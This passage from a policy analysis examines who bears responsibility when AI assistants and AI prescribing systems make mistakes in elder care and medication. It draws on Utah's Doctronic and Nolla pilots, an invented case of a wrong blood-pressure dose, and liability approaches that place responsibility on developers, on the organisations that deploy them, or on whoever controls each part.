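Doctronic's system asks patients about side effects, allergies and their other medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) originally listed 192 medicines, including donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for Alzheimer's disease. Some people who take them cannot reliably answer the system's questions. The system has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor, but a case may not appear complex or conflicting if the patient confidently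 gives a wrong answer.

### What is different

A dispensing robot in a private home is probably the closest comparison to an autonomous AI assistant, because no carer is there to watch it. But a dispenser sends an alert when it jams, and in Barcelona a colleague noticed within minutes that Temi was behaving strangely. If an assistant places a wrong order, the mistake may go unnoticed until the parcel arrives, and an older person who trusts the assistant may not notice even then.

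Speed and the number of users make the difference larger. Suppose 100,000 people use the same assistant and each reorders medicine once a month, or about 3,300 orders a day. If a remote update made the assistant misread one dose in 200, about 17 people a day would get the wrong tablets, and the total would pass 100 if the developer took a week to notice. A carer who handled 20 orders a month and made mistakes at the same rate would make about one every ten months.

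Remote updates can also fix faults quickly. Evondos filled in its customers' missing e-mail addresses itself, and a developer could withdraw a bad version everywhere within hours. But the care provider and the family need to know that the version has changed. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot that vendors may make significant changes to an AI system with less scrutiny once an organisation has accepted it. The Norwegian nursing homes kept their old routines until the new sensors were stable, which a care provider cannot easily do if the developer replaces the old version overnight.

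A care robot mostly endangers people near it, whereas an assistant with access to a phone and a bank account can harm people far away. If the assistant books the only wheelchair taxi in town for the wrong day, another passenger could miss a dialysis appointment. That passenger has no contract with the developer, the care provider or the family, and may never find out that software made the booking.

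Studies of care robots each followed one device or service, so they offer little guidance on a fault that affects thousands of homes on the same day.

### A wrong dose

In an invented case, Mr Novak is 83 and lives alone. His home care service gives him an assistant that manages his shopping, appointments and medicines. His daughter Eva helped set it up and receives its messages. In March his doctor cuts the dose of his blood pressure tablets from 10 mg to 5 mg because he has been dizzy, and a nurse from the service enters the change in his care record.

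The assistant has no access to that record. It relies on earlier orders at an online pharmacy, where the old prescription still has one repeat left. It orders the 10 mg tablets and tells Eva that her father's order is on its way. Mr Novak takes one each morning as usual, gets dizzy in the kitchen, falls and breaks his wrist.

| Party | Task responsibility | Accountability | Blameworthiness | Liability | Records needed |
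|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the assistant look for a newer prescription before ordering | Explain to the care provider why the assistant used the old one | Considerable, if it knew that old prescriptions can stay open and left out the check | Likely, if a court finds the software defective | Software version, the sources the assistant used, test results, similar complaints |
| Care provider | Decide whether the assistant suits Mr Novak, and make sure it gets changes of dose | Explain the mistake to Mr Novak and Eva | Probably the largest share, because it let the assistant order medicines without access to his current doses | Likely, if it failed to take reasonable care | Its assessment of Mr Novak, the settings and who chose them, the date of the nurse's entry |
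| Relative | Only what Eva agreed to do, such as reading messages | Tell the care provider what she saw and did | Little or none, because the message did not mention the dose | Unlikely | What she agreed to, the exact message, when she opened it |
| User | Take the tablets as directed, as far as he is able | Say what he took and when, if he can | None, unless he understood the change and ignored it | None, though carelessness could reduce his compensation | What staff told him about the new dose, the label on the packet |

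The doctor and the pharmacy belong in the investigation too, because neither of them cancelled the old prescription.

Each sense of responsibility needs its own evidence. A written agreement from before the accident would show whose task it was to pass on a new dose. The care provider needs the assistant's log to explain what happened, and an investigator judging blame has to know what each party knew and when. A claim for compensation also requires evidence that the tablets caused the fall, such as a blood pressure reading from that morning and the number of tablets left in the packet.

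Eva could have ended up in a moral crumple zone if the assistant had shown her the 10 mg dose and she had tapped "approve" while at work. The log would then contain her approval, although nobody had told her about the new dose. The log should therefore also record what was on her screen and how many other requests she had received that day.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah describes a safeguard that would probably have prevented the accident. The system must check Surescripts, a prescription database, for the patient's latest prescription. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician. It must also log every decision point for later review. If the developer and Mr Novak's home care service had each assumed that the other was checking doses, this would be an active responsibility gap, which they could have closed before he fell.

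### How Utah loosens its doctors' review

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the regulator in that field agrees. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Doctronic may only renew existing prescriptions. A year later, the state let an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

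*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which a doctor approves each of the AI's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, of 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments and may not treat severe acne.

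The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a different schedule, with two doctors approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. A pilot can move to the second stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a rule that should have blocked a prescription. The two accounts should match, because a doctor needs to know whether a colleague is also checking.

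Staged review puts most of the human effort at the start, when least is known about the system. Japan similarly requires nursing homes to try out sensors with normal staffing before they reduce the night shift. But 100 patients is too few to reliably find rare mistakes. If the AI made one serious error for every 500 patients, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 100.

Utah partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. Home care services rarely have such a clear plan for restoring visits they have cut. If thousands of patients had joined by then, returning to full review would require many more doctors, so the state should ask the company where it would find them.

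#### Doctors who disagree with the pilot

The best reason for these pilots is that many people struggle to see a doctor. In Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello notes that some patients cannot easily travel to a visit or pay for one, and that doctors are often not paid for renewing prescriptions by e-mail. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions also change little over time.

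Even so, in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot because they worried that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explained that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it did not show whether later phases would be safe. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

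Results from Doctronic's first five months are encouraging, though the sample was small. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed that request. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The remaining 3% were not necessarily dangerous, but if the AI renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month at the same rate, it would make 300 renewals that neither doctor would have supported. Under the original agreement, doctors in the last phase review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so they would see about 15 to 30 of the 300, after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions.

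#### The name on the prescription

A Doctronic doctor remains the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). The AI office says this keeps an accountable person behind every order. The doctor is easy to identify, but may have had no practical chance to prevent the mistake.

Under the original agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This protects doctors from some unfair blame, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI office's assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

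Patients can still sue, so a named doctor could become a liability sink. Utah reduces this risk by requiring companies to carry insurance against harm from the AI and forbidding broad liability disclaimers in their terms of use. Drug Topics reports that Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems the AI causes. But Mello thought the contract was unclear about the company's accountability if an error injured a patient.

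A state can waive only its own rules, so federal law may still apply to Nolla's system. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device and need federal review. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

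### Three ways to assign responsibility

Lawmakers and care providers could place most of the responsibility for an assistant on its developer or on the organisation that deploys it, or divide it according to who controls what, and each approach would have given Mr Novak a different person to ring.

#### Mainly the developer

The developer designed the assistant, holds its logs and can repair it for every user at once. It can also spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, whereas one family or small home care service might face a ruinous bill. In elder care, for example, customers could not have foreseen the 2019 Evondos fault. Recent law already partly supports holding developers responsible, since the EU's new product liability rules cover software and California's AB 316 rules out the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

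However, the developer of a general-purpose assistant may not know that a care service has connected it to the pharmacy account of a forgetful 83-year-old. The developer cannot assess him, train his daughter or make sure a nurse is free to answer an alert. If the developer had to pay for every failure, the care service would have less reason to do these things well.

#### Mainly the organisation that deploys the assistant

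A care provider chooses the assistant, knows the person who will use it and decides how many staff are on duty. Holding the provider responsible also gives an injured person a single party to seek compensation from. The provider can then try to recover the money from the developer, with whom it has a contract. In Finland, a municipality similarly keeps its statutory duty for medicines when a pharmacy packs the doses.

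An early case about a chatbot followed the same logic. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and he relied on that information. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information.

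Legislators and regulators have since written down similar principles. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a 2024 state law keeps consumer protection rules in force when someone uses AI, and in 2025 Utah confirmed that breaking those rules with AI leads to liability. Singapore went further in January 2026 by launching a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, which are assistants that can act. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The country's media and technology regulator updated the framework in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

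Under Singapore's framework, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, introduce technical controls and enable users to act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the risks the framework addresses include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Eva's quick tap on "approve" might be an example.

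According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them. For a care provider, "meaningfully accountable" should mean a named person with the time and authority to stop the assistant.

The main objection to this approach is that the organisation may have little control over the software. A small municipality cannot inspect a commercial model, refuse an overnight update or negotiate much with a large technology company. The approach also doesn't cover cases where a family installs the assistant with no organisation involved. Treating Eva as the deployer would give her duties that suit a care service with managers and lawyers.

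#### Whoever controls each part

Dividing responsibility by control is the fairest of the three options to the people involved. The developer is responsible for the software and its updates, the care provider for choosing users and assigning staff to respond to alerts, and a relative only for jobs they have accepted and can do. This gives everyone a reason to look after their own part, as the Norwegian night carers did with the alarm settings.

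This approach, though fair, may disadvantage the injured person. Mr Novak would have to find out who controlled the link between the pharmacy and the assistant, while the developer and the home care service each held half of the evidence. They could also blame each other, as the rental company and the organiser did in Hangzhou. Someone can also have control in name only, such as a tired relative who has an "approve" button but no way of checking the dose.

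#### What the care evidence favours

The evidence from elder care fairly strongly favours dividing tasks according to who has control. Växjö's alert routine, the health centre in Pyeongchang and the Norwegian homes are independent examples of either clear duties or repairs that worked because somebody gave a duty to a person who could carry it out. But the control has to be real. A care provider that cannot see what an assistant is about to order does not control its orders, whatever the terms of the contract.

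An injured person should probably be able to go to the care provider first for an explanation and compensation, and the provider and the developer can then settle how much each of them owes. Mr Novak already knows his home care service, and it can ask the developer for the logs more easily than he can. He should still be free to sue the developer, in case the service has no money or a court finds that the service did nothing wrong.

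This second step has weaker support. It rests on the Finnish decision on medicines, a few disputes about robots outside elder care, and reasoning about who can get evidence. No study compared how victims fared under different schemes.

The case for making the developer pay grows stronger as assistants become less like care robots. If one update causes 100 wrong orders in a week, it makes little sense for dozens of home care services to investigate the same fault separately. The developer should explain the fault to all of them, warn the users and pay for the harm. It should do the same for a family that bought the assistant directly, because that family has no care provider to help.
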